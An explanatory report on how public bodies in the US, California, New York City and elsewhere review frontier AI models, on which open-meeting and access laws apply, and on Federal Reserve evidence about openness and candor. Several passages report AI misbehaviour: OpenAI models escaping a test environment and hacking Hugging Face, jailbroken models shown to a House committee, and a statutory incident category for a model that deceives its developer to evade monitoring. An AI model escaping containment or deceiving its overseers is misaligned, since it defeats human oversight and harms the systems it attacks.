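# Public access to government reviews of frontier AI incidents and dangerous capabilities

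## Which government bodies review frontier AI, and in what kinds of session

Public bodies review frontier AI through hearings, briefings, tests and investigations, in which they examine the most capable models and question the companies that build them. Several reviews took place in 2026, as models became able to find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Some were livestreamed publicly, while others were closed, with no published transcript. At least one company discussed the same model in both settings within a few months.

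A developer may ask for privacy to protect its trade secrets, and officials may close a session because technical details could help an attacker. Both reasons can be sound, but legislators are using evidence from these sessions to write AI laws, and outsiders cannot check it when the sessions are closed. Most disputes so far have arisen in the United States, at the federal, state and city levels, under public-access rules that mostly predate the technology.

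### The models, tests and incidents under review

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Several lawmakers have defined the term more precisely by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to produce the model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a recurring example in the 2026 sessions. Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) that Anthropic withheld the model from public release because it could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws.

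Developers learn of such abilities through dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could seriously help with, or itself carry out, acts such as cyberattacks or weapons development. Kyla Guru, Anthropic's cyber threats policy manager, described one to California legislators in August 2026, in a session transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Two years earlier, she said, the company's model had scored close to zero on the cybersecurity tests it runs before every release. Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful review. Some parts of such a result are far more sensitive than others. The public can use the scores to see how fast the danger is growing, but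 anyone who obtains a working exploit for an unpatched flaw could use it in an attack.

The third term, critical safety incident, is a statutory one, and its scope is narrower than it sounds. SB 53 lists four events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
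- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

If thieves copy a model's weights and use them to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies, the developer must report it. If nobody is hurt, the theft alone does not qualify. (The act's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which includes a theft that leads only to property damage.) The injury requirement has already affected a real case. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A state official told the same August session that this breach did not meet the threshold for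 a report.

### Five kinds of proceeding

Strictly, a hearing is a formal session in which a public body takes evidence or argument. News coverage uses the word more loosely, and much of what governments do with AI companies does not fit the strict definition. The type of session determines who can attend and what the public can read afterward.

| Proceeding | Who normally attends | What record it leaves |
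|---|---|---|
| Legislative hearing | Committee members, witnesses, press and public | Video, transcript, written testimony, exhibits |
| Private briefing | Legislators or their staff, company or agency officials | Usually nothing public beyond what participants choose to tell |
| Advisory-board meeting | Appointed outside experts, agency officials, often public observers | Agenda, minutes, written recommendations |
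| Formal adjudication | A judge or hearing officer, the parties, their lawyers and witnesses | Transcript, exhibits and a reasoned decision, parts of which a judge may seal |
| Staff testing or investigation | Agency specialists, company engineers and lawyers | An internal file, and sometimes a published report |

Legislators hold hearings to inform a bill or oversee an industry, and many legislative bodies can compel witnesses to attend. Briefings are less formal. Nobody votes, and usually nobody testifies under oath. Press reports tend to blur the difference between closed and classified briefings. A closed briefing is one to which the host has not invited the public. At a classified briefing, officials present information that the government has formally marked as damaging to national security if disclosed, so staff need a security clearance to attend and nobody may repeat the classified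 part outside.

Advisory boards, such as the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which Congress set up to advise the president, make recommendations rather than decisions. An adjudication determines whether a particular party broke a particular rule. Under California's SB 53, the courts do this. The emergency office that receives incident reports cannot fine anyone, and only the state attorney general may sue for the civil penalty, which the Legislature capped at $1 million per violation.

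Staff work is the least visible of the five. Officials read the reports, run the tests and question the engineers. They may never hold a session that an outsider could ask to attend, so the public can only seek access to documents.

### The reviewing bodies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models for cyber and weapons-related capabilities, largely under voluntary agreements with developers. It publishes some results, but the administration has not released its framework for the voluntary federal tests.

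Congressional committees can hold hearings, request briefings and issue subpoenas, but they cannot license or block AI models. The House Homeland Security Committee has been among the most active on frontier AI, with briefings in 2026.

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the reports that frontier AI developers must file under SB 53. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Large developers must also send summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Developers submit both through a confidential portal, which members of the public can also use to report incidents, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. In September 2026, the governor signed two laws under which the state will set standards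 for independent AI auditors and keep a register of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act and can demand documents and evaluate models. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests models with developers' cooperation and has no comparable power to compel them. The institute does publish evaluations, and Guru told the California legislators that it had published its own evaluation of Mythos Preview.

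Parliaments and city councils can also review frontier AI whenever they choose. Twin Cities News Talk's *AI Leaders Struggle To Address Safety Risks* (2026) reported that a House of Commons committee had invited leaders of the main US developers to an urgent hearing on October 13, 2026. The report is an AI-assisted radio summary, so it is a weak source.

### From closed forums to a ten-hour public hearing

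The best-known closed sessions are the nine "AI Insight Forums" that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organized in 2023, where technology executives and others spoke to senators. Neither the public nor the press could watch, and the Senate released no comprehensive record, according to Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. Outsiders had to rely on an independent account compiled by Tech Policy Press. Hickok and Rotenberg are not neutral, since they wrote to Schumer in June 2023 to object. They argue that the secrecy contributed to the failure of several AI bills, but Schumer blamed Senate Republicans, and bills stall for too many reasons for this episode to show who is right. Their account of what the public could see is more reliable. Their title calls the forums hearings, but off-the-record meetings like these are,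 strictly speaking, briefings, so a rule that opens hearings may not cover them.

Three years later, the House Homeland Security Committee held several kinds of session within a month. On April 23, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed its staff in two separate classified sessions. Most public information about these sessions comes from a committee aide, who told Axios that they covered recent frontier models, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had also briefed several other House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House.

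That same week the House Homeland Security Committee hosted a closed demonstration of "jailbroken" models, which users have manipulated to get past their safeguards. The committee publicized the event in *ICYMI—Politico* (2026), and members described to reporters how such tools could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. The public can sometimes learn about a closed session, then, but the participants choose what to disclose.

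On May 13, Anthropic gave committee members a closed briefing with a live demonstration of Mythos. CyberScoop reported in *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* that the committee's top Democrat, Bennie Thompson, and the chair of its cybersecurity subcommittee, Andy Ogles, could not attend. Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's top Democrat, also missed it and was to get a summary from staff, whereas a hearing would have left her a video or a transcript. Ogles said he planned to hold a hearing on Mythos, and committee Democrats asked for a classified briefing. Together with the closed briefing, these would have given the committee three kinds of session on the same model.

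AI companies sometimes host the sessions themselves. On May 7 and 8, Anthropic held sessions for the chief information officers of federal agencies on defending their systems against AI-powered attacks. The public account of these sessions, Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026), is based on unnamed sources familiar with the meetings.

By contrast, two California Assembly committees held a public joint informational hearing on August 10, 2026, with OpenAI and Anthropic on the first panel. Jacqui Irwin, who chaired it, said at the start that the Assembly was livestreaming the session and would post a recording, and that members of the public could comment in person. According to the CalMatters transcript, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told the committees that the state knew of the recent cases from the companies' voluntary public disclosures,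 not from any reporting duty. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, later asked him whether the SB 53 portal had received any reports. Snow gave no number, but said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents. Bauer-Kahan replied that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53. A private briefing would have left no public record of this admission about the new law's reach.

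The session was open to the public, but it was not a cross-examination. Irwin asked for answers of about three minutes, and Guru spent part of her time describing the credits and training that Anthropic offers to state and local governments.

The New York City Council went furthest in seeking testimony from AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to appear under oath at its hearing on October 5, 2026, and the council subpoenaed SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (Stan, 2026, *'These firms owe it to the public': NYC Council subpoenas SpaceXAI*). SpaceXAI sent a letter instead of attending, and the city is pursuing legal action, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. The city called the hearing the first of its kind in the world. Whether it was depends on how that kind is defined, since California legislators had questioned two of the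 same firms eight weeks earlier.

*NYC Council hearing transcripts*, a free archive run by the civic technology group BetaNYC, contains just over ten hours of proceedings with 106 speakers, along with 45 of the council's own documents. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, head of its Frontier Red Team, to testify. According to The Hill, Graham had also helped lead the closed briefing in Washington in May. This suggests that a developer can have its technical staff testify publicly when a legislature insists, even if it still withholds some information. Although the New York hearing was public, Council Speaker Julie Menin invited current and former employees of the companies to come forward "either on the record or confidentially," as Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*.

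### The questions in order

An official deciding whether to close a session faces five questions, as does a journalist or judge who wants to test that decision. Answering them in order saves work, because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary or change what they are about.

1. Does a rule of openness apply? This turns on the body and on the kind of session. If no rule covers a staff briefing, its hosts need no legal ground to keep the public out, and anyone who wants to know what happened has to pursue the records.
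2. Is there a ground to close? Where a rule does apply, a preference for privacy is not enough. The body needs a ground that the rule recognizes, such as the protection of trade secrets or classified information.
3. Is the claim of harm made out? Whoever wants the doors shut should be able to identify the information, the person or interest that disclosure would hurt, and how the hurt would come about. "Our evaluations are sensitive" does none of this. An exploit for a named, unpatched flaw does all of it.
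4. What notice is due? The public may be entitled to learn beforehand that a session will be closed and why, and to find the decision on record afterwards. Without notice, nobody can object in time.
5. What can the body still publish? A valid reason to withhold one exhibit seldom covers a whole day of testimony. Developers in California already work under a rule of this sort: when they redact the safety documents that SB 53 makes them publish, they must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the secrecy allows.

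## Does an open-meeting rule cover the review?

Open-meeting rules don't cover most federal reviews of frontier models. Whether a rule applies depends mainly on who is meeting and much less on the subject, so a meeting doesn't have to be public just because it concerns a dangerous model. Separate rules apply to federal commissions, advisory committees, Congress, and state and local bodies. If none of them covers a review, the First Amendment may still give the public a right to attend, though courts disagree about how far that right extends beyond criminal trials.

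### Federal agencies and the Sunshine Act

Unless one of ten exemptions applies, the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 (5 U.S.C. § 552b) gives the public the right to observe "every portion of every meeting" of a covered agency, but not the right to speak.

The act covers an agency only if two or more members lead it jointly and the President appointed most of them with the Senate's consent. About 50 agencies qualify, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, according to *Government in the Sunshine Act*, an overview by the Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies federal agency procedure. Several safety regulators, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the National Transportation Safety Board, also have Sunshine rules.

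The Sunshine Act does not cover the bodies that do most of the federal work on frontier models. It excludes cabinet departments and other agencies run by a single official, as the North Carolina Press Association explains in *What is the federal Government in the Sunshine Act*. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which is run by one secretary, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Central Intelligence Agency each have one director. The exclusion is not limited to AI or secret work. The Digital Media Law Project gives the Environmental Protection Agency as an example in *Access to Federal Agency Meetings*. CAISI's staff can test a model, question its engineers and advise the secretary without ever holding a meeting that the act would open. If Congress gave the same job to a five-member commission, the act would cover the commissioners' meetings but not their staff's laboratory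 work.

Even at a covered agency, many gatherings do not count as meetings. The statute defines a meeting as deliberations that involve enough members to act for the agency and that "determine or result in" official business. The leading case on these words is *FCC v. ITT World Communications, Inc.* (1984), which arose from conferences that FCC members attended with European and Canadian regulators. The commissioners hoped to persuade the Europeans to accept more competition in overseas telecommunications. ITT, one of three American companies already in that market, sued to make the FCC hold the conferences in public. Two lower courts sided with ITT, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed them.

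The Court gave two reasons. First, the three commissioners who attended were too few to act for what was then a seven-member commission. They were a quorum of its Telecommunications Committee, but the FCC had formally delegated to that committee only the power to approve carriers' applications, and no applications came up at the conferences. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the act covers discussions that "effectively predetermine official actions," which must be focused enough on particular proposals that members are likely to form reasonably firm positions on them. Background discussion is exempt. Powell supported this reading with the drafting history, in which the Senate had replaced "gathering" with "deliberations." Second, the FCC had neither convened the conferences nor controlled their procedures, so they were not meetings "of an agency."

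A developer might invite every FTC commissioner to watch its new model break into a test network, much as Anthropic invited agency information officers to its sessions in May 2026. The company would be the host and the commissioners would be there to learn, so the event would probably not be a meeting on either ground. If the commissioners stayed behind to decide what order to issue against the company, the event would become a meeting, but outsiders would have trouble telling when that happened.

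Powell's practical point was fair. The American Bar Association had warned the Court that, under the lower court's reading, agency members would have to follow the act's procedures whenever they discussed official matters with outsiders. But on a subject this technical, a commissioner may well make up her mind during the demonstration and only confirm her decision at the public meeting.

The narrow definition allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to drop a rule that was more open than the law required. Under its original 1977 regulations, any discussion of agency business by three or more commissioners counted as a meeting, however informal (NRC 1999). In 1999 the commission replaced that rule with the Supreme Court's wording. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the group argued that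 the public had an obvious interest in discussions of nuclear safety. The D.C. Circuit upheld the change in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. NRC* (2000) because the commission had copied the Supreme Court's interpretation word for word.

Members can also decide without meeting, since the act opens the meetings an agency holds but does not require it to hold any. ACUS lists two appeals court decisions, from 1978 and 2018, that allow members to vote individually in writing.

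### Advisory committees

An agency with a single head can still come under an open-meeting rule when it seeks collective advice from outsiders. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972, now chapter 10 of the same *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* (2024), applies to groups that the President or an agency sets up or uses for advice. It excludes groups made up wholly of federal officers and employees, so it covers a committee only if at least one member comes from outside that workforce, as Marchsteiner explains in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. A task force of only CAISI and NSA staff could meet in private indefinitely, but if the agencies appointed a university researcher to it, they would probably have to open its advisory meetings.

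FACA meetings are public by default. To close one, the President or the head of the agency must find in writing that a Sunshine Act exemption applies. The committee must keep detailed minutes whether the meeting is open or closed. Congress exempted committees of the CIA and the Federal Reserve outright, and those of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence when the director finds that national security prevents compliance. These exemptions don't cover the NSA, so a panel of outside AI experts advising it would need a different one. Some other statutes provide exemptions. The Secretary of Homeland Security, for instance, may exempt that department's advisory committees by publishing a notice.

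Whether FACA applies depends largely on whether a group counts as a "committee". The General Services Administration, which oversees these bodies, reissued its rules in December 2025. The eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025) lists many gatherings that FACA does not cover, including roundtables, workshops, listening sessions and fact-finding meetings at which officials want individual opinions rather than a joint recommendation. It also excludes exchanges of facts with an official and meetings at which an agency helps companies write guidance for themselves. CAISI can therefore ask six researchers in private for their separate views of a test result, but FACA applies if it has them meet regularly and agree on whether the model is safe to release.

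Under the same regulations, subcommittees can also generally meet in private if they report only to the parent committee and it deliberates on their advice before adopting it. An AI committee could therefore send the sensitive test results to a small working group and hold only the later discussion in public.

A pending bill would create an advisory body specifically for frontier AI. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026, would establish an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Federal officials would choose some members, and the Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, including some affiliated with AI developers. The board would design capability tests and write best practices, and it would follow FACA-style rules on notice, records and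 minutes.

The bill would then remove much of that openness. The board could hold closed sessions "notwithstanding" FACA's section on meetings whenever the Commerce Secretary found that the discussion involved certain kinds of sensitive information, including anything exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA gives the public a right to government records, subject to nine exemptions, one of which protects agencies' internal deliberations. ACUS notes that Congress left that protection out of the Sunshine Act because it wanted the public to see members deliberate. Under the Warner bill, the secretary might be able to close an ordinary policy discussion that no Sunshine Act exemption would cover. The same clause appears to remove the duty to give written reasons for closing a session.

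### Congress

The Sunshine Act does not apply to congressional committees, so each chamber sets its own rules. In the House, a committee hearing is open unless the committee votes to close it. The vote must be recorded and held in open session with a majority of the committee's members present, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). Most committees can use the same procedure to close one more day of hearings, while a few, including Homeland Security, can close up to five more consecutive days. Other House members may still attend a closed hearing unless the full House votes to exclude them.

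Paragraph 26.5b of the U.S. *Standing Rules of the Senate* similarly requires committee meetings, "including meetings to conduct hearings," to be open unless the members vote to close them. One vote can close a series of meetings on the same subject for up to 14 calendar days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Rules Affecting Committees*. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Rule I—Meetings of the Committee* repeats these terms.

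House practice treats briefings differently from hearings. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Committee Rules* includes the rules that the House Homeland Security Committee adopted for the 2017–2018 Congress. They required the chairman to give members notice of a briefing but guaranteed public access only to "meetings and hearings." The committee may have reworded them since, but they fit what it did in 2026. Its closed sessions with OpenAI and Anthropic were briefings, so they did not need the public vote required to close a hearing. A chair can avoid the open-hearing rule by calling a session a briefing or a roundtable.

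Schumer's AI Insight Forums were even further outside these rules, because he organized them as majority leader and the Senate's open-meeting rule applies to committees and subcommittees. In their letter of objection, Hickok and Rotenberg asked him to release the briefing materials and open later sessions. They appealed to the principle that Congress should work in the open, which was probably their best argument, but he was free to refuse.

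### California and New York

California's Bagley-Keene Open Meeting Act covers state boards and commissions with several members, and its Ralph M. Brown Act covers local ones. Cal OES has a single director, so neither law opens its reviews of incident reports to the public. For legislative committees, the state constitution requires open proceedings, with limited exceptions, and makes the Legislature post recordings within 24 hours. Nothing obliged the Assembly committees to call their livestreamed hearing in August 2026, but once they did, these requirements applied to it.

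New York's Open Meetings Law applies to public bodies of two or more members that need a quorum to do business, including the New York City Council and its committees. The law exempts judicial and quasi-judicial proceedings, so a state tribunal that judged an AI company's conduct might be exempt.

California and New York define a meeting more broadly than the federal courts do. In California, a gathering of a majority of a board's members counts as a meeting even if they only hear about a matter within the board's jurisdiction. New York courts have applied the state's open-meeting law to work sessions where nobody votes. A state AI board would therefore usually have to let the public into a demonstration that FCC commissioners could attend in private.

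### The First Amendment right of access

The Constitution has no general open-meeting clause. The constitutional right of access comes from *Richmond Newspapers v. Virginia* (1980), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment gives the press and public a right to attend criminal trials. A Virginia judge had closed a man's fourth trial for the same killing at the defense's request. Chief Justice Warren Burger relied on the centuries-old practice of open trials in England and America. Justice William Brennan agreed about the history but wanted courts to also consider what openness contributes to the proceeding.

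The Court combined these ideas in *Press-Enterprise v. Superior Court* (1986), often called Press-Enterprise II. A California magistrate had closed the entire 41-day preliminary hearing of a nurse accused of murdering 12 patients. Under the resulting "experience and logic" test, a judge asks whether the place and process have historically been open, and whether public access plays a significant positive role in how the process works. If both answers are yes, the public has a qualified right to attend. The government can still close the hearing, but only on specific findings that closure is essential to protect a more important interest and goes no further than necessary.

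The Supreme Court has never applied this right outside criminal cases. Lower courts have extended it to civil trials, but after the September 11, 2001 attacks they split over whether it covers agency hearings. The chief immigration judge, Michael Creppy, had ordered immigration judges to close every deportation hearing that the Justice Department labeled of "special interest" to its terrorism investigation. News organizations sued in Michigan and New Jersey.

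In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (2002), the Sixth Circuit ruled for the press. Judge Damon Keith reasoned that a deportation hearing works much like a trial, with opposing parties, evidence and a judge. Congress had passed laws closing the hearings of people stopped at the border, but had never closed deportation hearings. Public scrutiny also mattered more because the people facing deportation had few other protections against official error. Keith accepted that preventing terrorism was a compelling interest, but he objected to the blanket closure order because immigration judges could have closed individual hearings, or parts of them, after making findings.

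About six weeks later, a divided Third Circuit reached the opposite result in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft* (2002). Chief Judge Edward Becker found no tradition of openness comparable to that of criminal trials. Officials had sometimes held deportation hearings in prisons, hospitals and private homes, and the formal presumption of openness dated only from 1964 regulations. Becker also thought courts had been applying the logic test carelessly. Nearly every proceeding passes if a judge considers only the benefits of access, so he considered the harms too. He deferred to the FBI's warning that terrorists could piece together harmless-looking details to learn what investigators knew. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2003 and has not resolved the split.

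Becker was right that a test of benefits alone excludes very little. But under his approach, if a general account of harm defeats the right of access at the outset, no judge asks whether the particular hearing would cause that harm. Keith also gave weight to security, but at a later stage, when the government has to justify closing the particular hearing rather than hearings of that kind in general. His order of analysis seems better suited to AI cases, where an exploit and an executive's account of an error may come up on the same afternoon.

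The Second Circuit later extended the right to a much lower-level agency. New York City's transit authority ran a tribunal for people accused of breaking subway and bus rules, and it let the accused exclude observers. In *New York Civil Liberties Union v. New York City Transit Authority* (2011), the court held that this policy violated the First Amendment. The tribunal was only a few decades old, but criminal courts had previously heard its cases in public, and that history of openness still counted after the state moved the cases to an agency.

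### How far the right could reach an AI hearing

A hearing on a frontier AI incident has no history of its own, so much depends on how broadly a court describes the process. The court will find a long history if it describes the process as "hearings to decide whether a company broke a safety law", but none if it describes it as "hearings about loss of control of an AI model". The transit decision favors the broader description for any tribunal that finds violations and imposes fines. The Third Circuit itself later ruled, in *Delaware Coalition for Open Government v. Strine* (2013), that the public had a right to attend a new kind of proceeding. A 2009 Delaware law had let the state's business court judges arbitrate large disputes in secret, and the Third Circuit compared these sessions with both arbitrations and ordinary civil trials.

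Location would matter too. The Third Circuit requires both experience and logic to establish a right of access, but the Ninth Circuit said in *In re Copley Press* (2008) that logic alone may be enough. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where several leading developers have their headquarters.

An investigative hearing is a harder case, because it is held to find causes rather than to judge anyone. The closest precedent is *Society of Professional Journalists v. Secretary of Labor* (1985), which followed a fire that killed 27 people in Utah's Wilberg coal mine in 1984. A federal district court held that the press had a right to attend the government's formal fact-finding hearing on the disaster. An appeals court later vacated the ruling because the dispute had become moot, so the ruling is not binding. Its reasoning would still help a journalist shut out of a formal AI incident hearing.

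The claim to public access is weakest for capability tests and private briefings. Neither resembles a trial or has a tradition of openness, and a test may have to be secret if publishing the questions would spoil it. A court that opened them to the public would also have trouble explaining why bank examinations and weapons inspections should stay closed.

### No dedicated hearing process yet

As of early December 2026, no enacted law in the United States or the European Union appears to create a dedicated hearing process for frontier AI incidents. California's SB 53 relies on incident reports, as does New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025. SB 53 leaves penalty cases to the ordinary courts, where the public can normally attend. The EU AI Act entitles a developer to be heard before the Commission fines it, but does not provide for a public hearing. The Warner bill would set up a board,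 a voluntary reporting system and a public incident database, but no hearings on individual incidents. For now, public access depends on which existing body handles the matter.

| Type of body and session | Governing rule | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-member federal agency, members deliberating (FTC, FCC, NRC) | Sunshine Act | Open |
| The same members at a background briefing | None, after the ITT decision | Closed |
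| Agency with a single head (Commerce, CAISI, NSA) | None | Closed |
| Federal advisory committee with outside members | FACA | Open |
| House or Senate committee hearing | House Rule XI or Senate Rule XXVI | Open |
| Congressional briefing or roundtable | None | Host decides |
| California legislative committee or New York City Council hearing | State constitution or Open Meetings Law | Open |
| Cal OES review of an incident report | None | Closed |
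| Trial-like agency hearing on an AI company's conduct | First Amendment, if a court extends it | Unsettled |

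## Should hearings be open by default?

Hearings on frontier AI should probably be open by default, though officials should be able to close parts of them for stated reasons. The case for taking testimony in private is weaker than the case for keeping incident reports confidential or letting officials deliberate in private, but people who want closed hearings often treat all three as one question.

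The default determines whether a hearing is open when nobody argues either way. If hearings are open by default, a company that wants privacy has to ask for it and explain why. Closing them by default means that a journalist has to ask for access, often without knowing what the hearing is about or even that it is taking place.

### What the public gains

Few legislators can judge a technical claim about a frontier model unaided, and open hearings let outside experts help. Suppose a developer testifies that its model failed a test of bioweapons capability. A researcher watching the livestream might notice that the company tested the model without the search tools its customers get, and could write to the committee before it drafted a bill. In a closed session, there may be nobody who would think to ask about those tools.

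Research on the Federal Reserve offers a small example of outsiders catching a mistake. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, used transcripts to count how often members of the Fed's rate-setting committee disagreed aloud with their chairman. She reported that voting members objected to his interest-rate proposal 28% of the time. Two other economists alerted her to an error, and the corrected figure was 11.8%. The transcripts and her dataset were both public, so anyone could check the count.

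Open hearings do not guarantee this kind of scrutiny. ACUS's *Improvements in the Administration of the Government in the Sunshine Act* (1984) records complaints that people at open agency meetings often could not follow the discussion, partly because they lacked the documents being discussed. A closed body can also hire its own experts and bind them to secrecy. That works for problems officials already suspect, but the officials choose the experts and may not include a critic.

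Openness also makes favoritism harder to hide. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes how President Trump met the heads of the frontier AI companies in late September that year, and they signed a voluntary safety accord. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson attended the signing and revealed the next morning that his agency had been investigating several of the signatories for weeks. Days later, Trump appointed him to a task force that manages the government's relationship with the same companies.

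Austin, who argues for more democratic control of AI, thinks the accord could be a favor to the companies, because it appears to let them coordinate on safety without antitrust trouble. It could also be a threat, since officials remain free to bring antitrust cases against coordination they dislike. Outsiders have little way to tell which it is, because the discussions were private.

An open-hearing rule would not have applied to those discussions, though, because they were not hearings. A strict rule might even make private meetings more attractive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building an industry body to coordinate testing and incident reporting, and the Sunshine Act does not cover private organizations. Whether openness improves scrutiny or just moves substantive discussion elsewhere is partly an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from the Federal Reserve.

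### Candor at the Federal Reserve

The main argument for closure is that people speak more freely in private. They can admit doubt, try out an idea or contradict a superior without worrying how it will look. James Madison thought secrecy had been essential to the Constitutional Convention of 1787 for this reason. In 1993 Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, told Congress that his committee could not work well if members feared that their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" would be published.

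A change at the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, soon tested his prediction. The committee's 19 members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks, and 12 of the 19 vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, as a House committee pressed the Fed to become more open, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to future meetings.

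This gave researchers word-for-word records from before and after members learned that the public would read them. The comparison is more informative than most because the change was unexpected and concerns about the quality of discussion had not prompted it.

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) examined whether Federal Reserve officials disagreed less openly after the Fed agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its interest rate meetings. The chair, Alan Greenspan, usually proposed a rate and then asked each member for a view. The study coded whether each member disagreed aloud with his proposal at meetings from 1989 to 1997. Members were less likely to do so after 1993, even after accounting for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. The same analysis of formal votes, which the Fed had published throughout, found no effect.

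Simple counts of dissent are harder to interpret. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) uses Meade's dataset to compare four years on either side of 1993. Voting members voiced disagreement 48 times in the earlier period and 27 times in the later one, a fall from about 15% of opportunities to 8%. But dissenting votes fell more steeply, from 35 to 13. Publishing transcripts should not have directly changed votes that were already public, so something else may also have been reducing dissent, perhaps Greenspan's growing authority. Easier decisions are a less likely explanation, because the committee changed rates ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one.

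*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) examines how members spoke as well as whether they disagreed. It counts words, questions and numbers, and uses a statistical method to sort speech into topics. It also separates each meeting's economic discussion, in which members presented views they had spent weeks preparing, from the policy discussion, in which they reacted to Greenspan's proposal and to one another.

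The policy discussion became more scripted. Members spoke at greater length but less often, and they asked fewer questions.

| Measure in the policy discussion | Average change after 1993 | Change for newer members relative to veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +29.9% | No significant difference |
| Statements | −15.7% | −33.7% |
| Questions | −29.4% | −52.1% |
| Numbers cited | +44.6% | +77.8% |

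The averages need some caution because the Fed began lightly editing its transcripts after 1993. If the editors removed short interjections, the count of statements would have fallen anyway. Changes in the economy could also have altered what members talked about. The last column of the table is more persuasive because it compares newcomers with colleagues at the same meetings who had 20 more years at the Fed. Newcomers have more to prove, so publicity should affect them most, and it did. The estimated probability that they would voice no dissent also rose relative to veterans, by about 3.5% of its earlier average. Across all members, however, that probability did not change significantly.

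Newcomers also prepared more. In the economic discussion, they cited many more numbers than before, relative to veterans, and raised a wider range of topics. Hansen and colleagues tried to weigh this better preparation against the greater conformity by measuring influence, or how well one member's topics predicted what colleagues discussed later. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including with Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity.

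That conclusion is reasonable but goes a little beyond the measurements. Colleagues might take up a newcomer's topic because it is useful, or because everyone now sticks to safe, well-documented topics. Neither study shows whether the committee set better or worse interest rates. There is strong evidence, however, that publicity changes how people talk.

### From rate-setters to witnesses

Unlike FOMC members, who were colleagues making a decision together, a witness at an AI safety hearing gives evidence to people who will decide something later, usually by reading a prepared statement and answering questions. Testimony is closest to the Fed's economic discussion, where publicity led newer members to bring more data. The policy discussion, where members conformed more, resembles the conversation legislators or commissioners have afterward about what to do. If the Fed results apply to hearings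 at all, they support public testimony more than they support public deliberation.

Witnesses from AI companies probably face greater pressure than Fed members did, so a public hearing could inhibit them more than the transcripts inhibited the Fed. A Fed member risked looking foolish five years later, whereas a company's head of security might face a lawsuit, a falling share price or dismissal within days of a livestream. Closing the hearing would remove only some of that pressure, because the officials asking the questions may have power over the company, and an executive who fears a fine has reason to be careful even in private.

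The results for newcomers suggest that a junior engineer who saw a model escape its test environment may be the witness most likely to go quiet in public. That engineer may also know more than the executive the company sends. An investigator can interview the engineer privately and still question the executive in an open session. The New York City Council allowed for this in October 2026, when its speaker invited employees to come forward confidentially even though the hearing was public.

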